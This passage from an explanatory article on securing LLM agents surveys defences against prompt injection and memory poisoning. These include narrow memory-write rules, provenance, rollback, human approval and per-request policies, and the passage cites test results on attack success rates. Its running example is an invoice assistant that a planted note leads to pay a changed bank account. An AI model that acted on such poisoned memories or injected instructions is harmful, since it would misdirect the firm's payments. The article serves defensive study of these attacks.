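A narrow write rule specifies what the agent may save and from which sources. A rule for the invoice assistant could let it save preferences only from the office manager's own messages and never let it save bank details, which belong in the supplier list. The rule would block the false note about the print shop's account, however convincing the note was, and the firm would lose little. AM-Sentry, the defence by Torres and colleagues, is more flexible because a model scores each proposed memory and the developer can choose among three levels of strictness.

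Each entry should also carry its provenance, such as the email, sender and date behind it. Ma and colleagues give a precise condition for records that an agent can both write and later trust. The rule for writing a value must be at least as strict as the rule for every later use:

$$\text{Adm}_t(m_{\text{write}}) \subseteq \text{Adm}_t(m_{\text{use}})$$

If every change to a trusted record must pass a check, an account number that the assistant may not pay today can't enter a record that it will rely on next month. Trusted records provably stay trustworthy over any number of steps, provided they were sound at the start and every change passed the check. The proof covers structured records such as transactions and would be harder to apply to free-text notes.

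In tests by Gao and colleagues, using provenance only as a weight worked well against attacks split across several records but barely helped against dormant attacks.

The evidence for quarantine, expiry and rollback is indirect. Quarantine would hold a note based on outside material separately until the office manager confirmed it. An expiry date would delete the note after a set time unless someone renewed it, but true notes would be deleted this way too. Waiting for a planted memory to lose its influence isn't reliable, since in tests by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues one system was still affected at the same rate after more than 30 sessions.

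Rollback would restore the memory to its state before the attack. Gao and colleagues found that removing the planted records usually works. However, finding every affected entry is difficult because agents write new entries based on old ones. The application would need to record which earlier entries each new one was based on, or restore the whole store to an earlier date and lose everything saved since.

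### Asking a person

A person can settle questions that the agent can't. The office manager could call the print shop on a number from last year's paperwork and ask whether it has changed banks. In tests by Shi and colleagues, having a person review the first policy and every new permission reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero.

The reviewer's job in that test was to remove inappropriate rules, whereas an office manager mainly wants the invoice paid. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations, since people who are constantly asked for approval start saying yes to everything. Willison points out that caution isn't enough to prevent such lapses. The security researcher Troy Hunt, for example, fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

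Asking users for approval less often should help. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates added permissions and so needed approval. At that rate, if an assistant made 50 updates a day, the office manager would see three requests instead of 50. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask more questions at the start of a task and learn the user's preferences, as a new human assistant would. The assistant would store those preferences as memories, which would need protection too.

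The request should also include the details the office manager needs to spot a problem. "Pay €480 to the print shop?" gives the manager no reason to refuse. A better request would show the account number, warn that it differs from the one on the supplier list, and identify the email that supplied it. Ordinary software should generate this message from the tool call and its labels, because a misled model could leave out these details.

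### The loss of flexibility

The main objection to strict designs is that people use agents for tasks nobody has planned in detail, including the context-dependent tasks that many defences can't support. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose patterns for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks", a limit they consider worthwhile for the security it provides. This approach suits an agent with a narrow job, but it doesn't answer the objection for a general-purpose assistant.

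Ma and colleagues instead try to reduce the loss by fitting the rules to each request. They tested this by replacing ROPE's router with fixed policies, again using GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn. When every sensitive value had to come from the user's request, the agent completed 18.3% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. When the agent could use any value it had encountered, it completed 35.0% of tasks, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. With the router, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Much of the drop in task completion under strict rules therefore came from applying them to every request.

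ROPE's agents still completed fewer tasks than undefended ones, between 59% and 84% as many across the four models. The router in these tests was Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than GPT-4o mini. With three cheaper routers, GPT-4o mini completed only 20.0–23.3% of tasks, and up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded.

Designers also disagree about how much security is enough. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Xiang and colleagues reply that human assistants make mistakes too, and that a general-purpose agent can't offer perfect security. The firm can protect its invoice assistant without settling this disagreement. It rarely adds suppliers, so it can restrict payments to approved accounts and have a person verify each change to the list. A coding agent has no comparable list, because the files and commands it needs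 often become clear only after it starts work.
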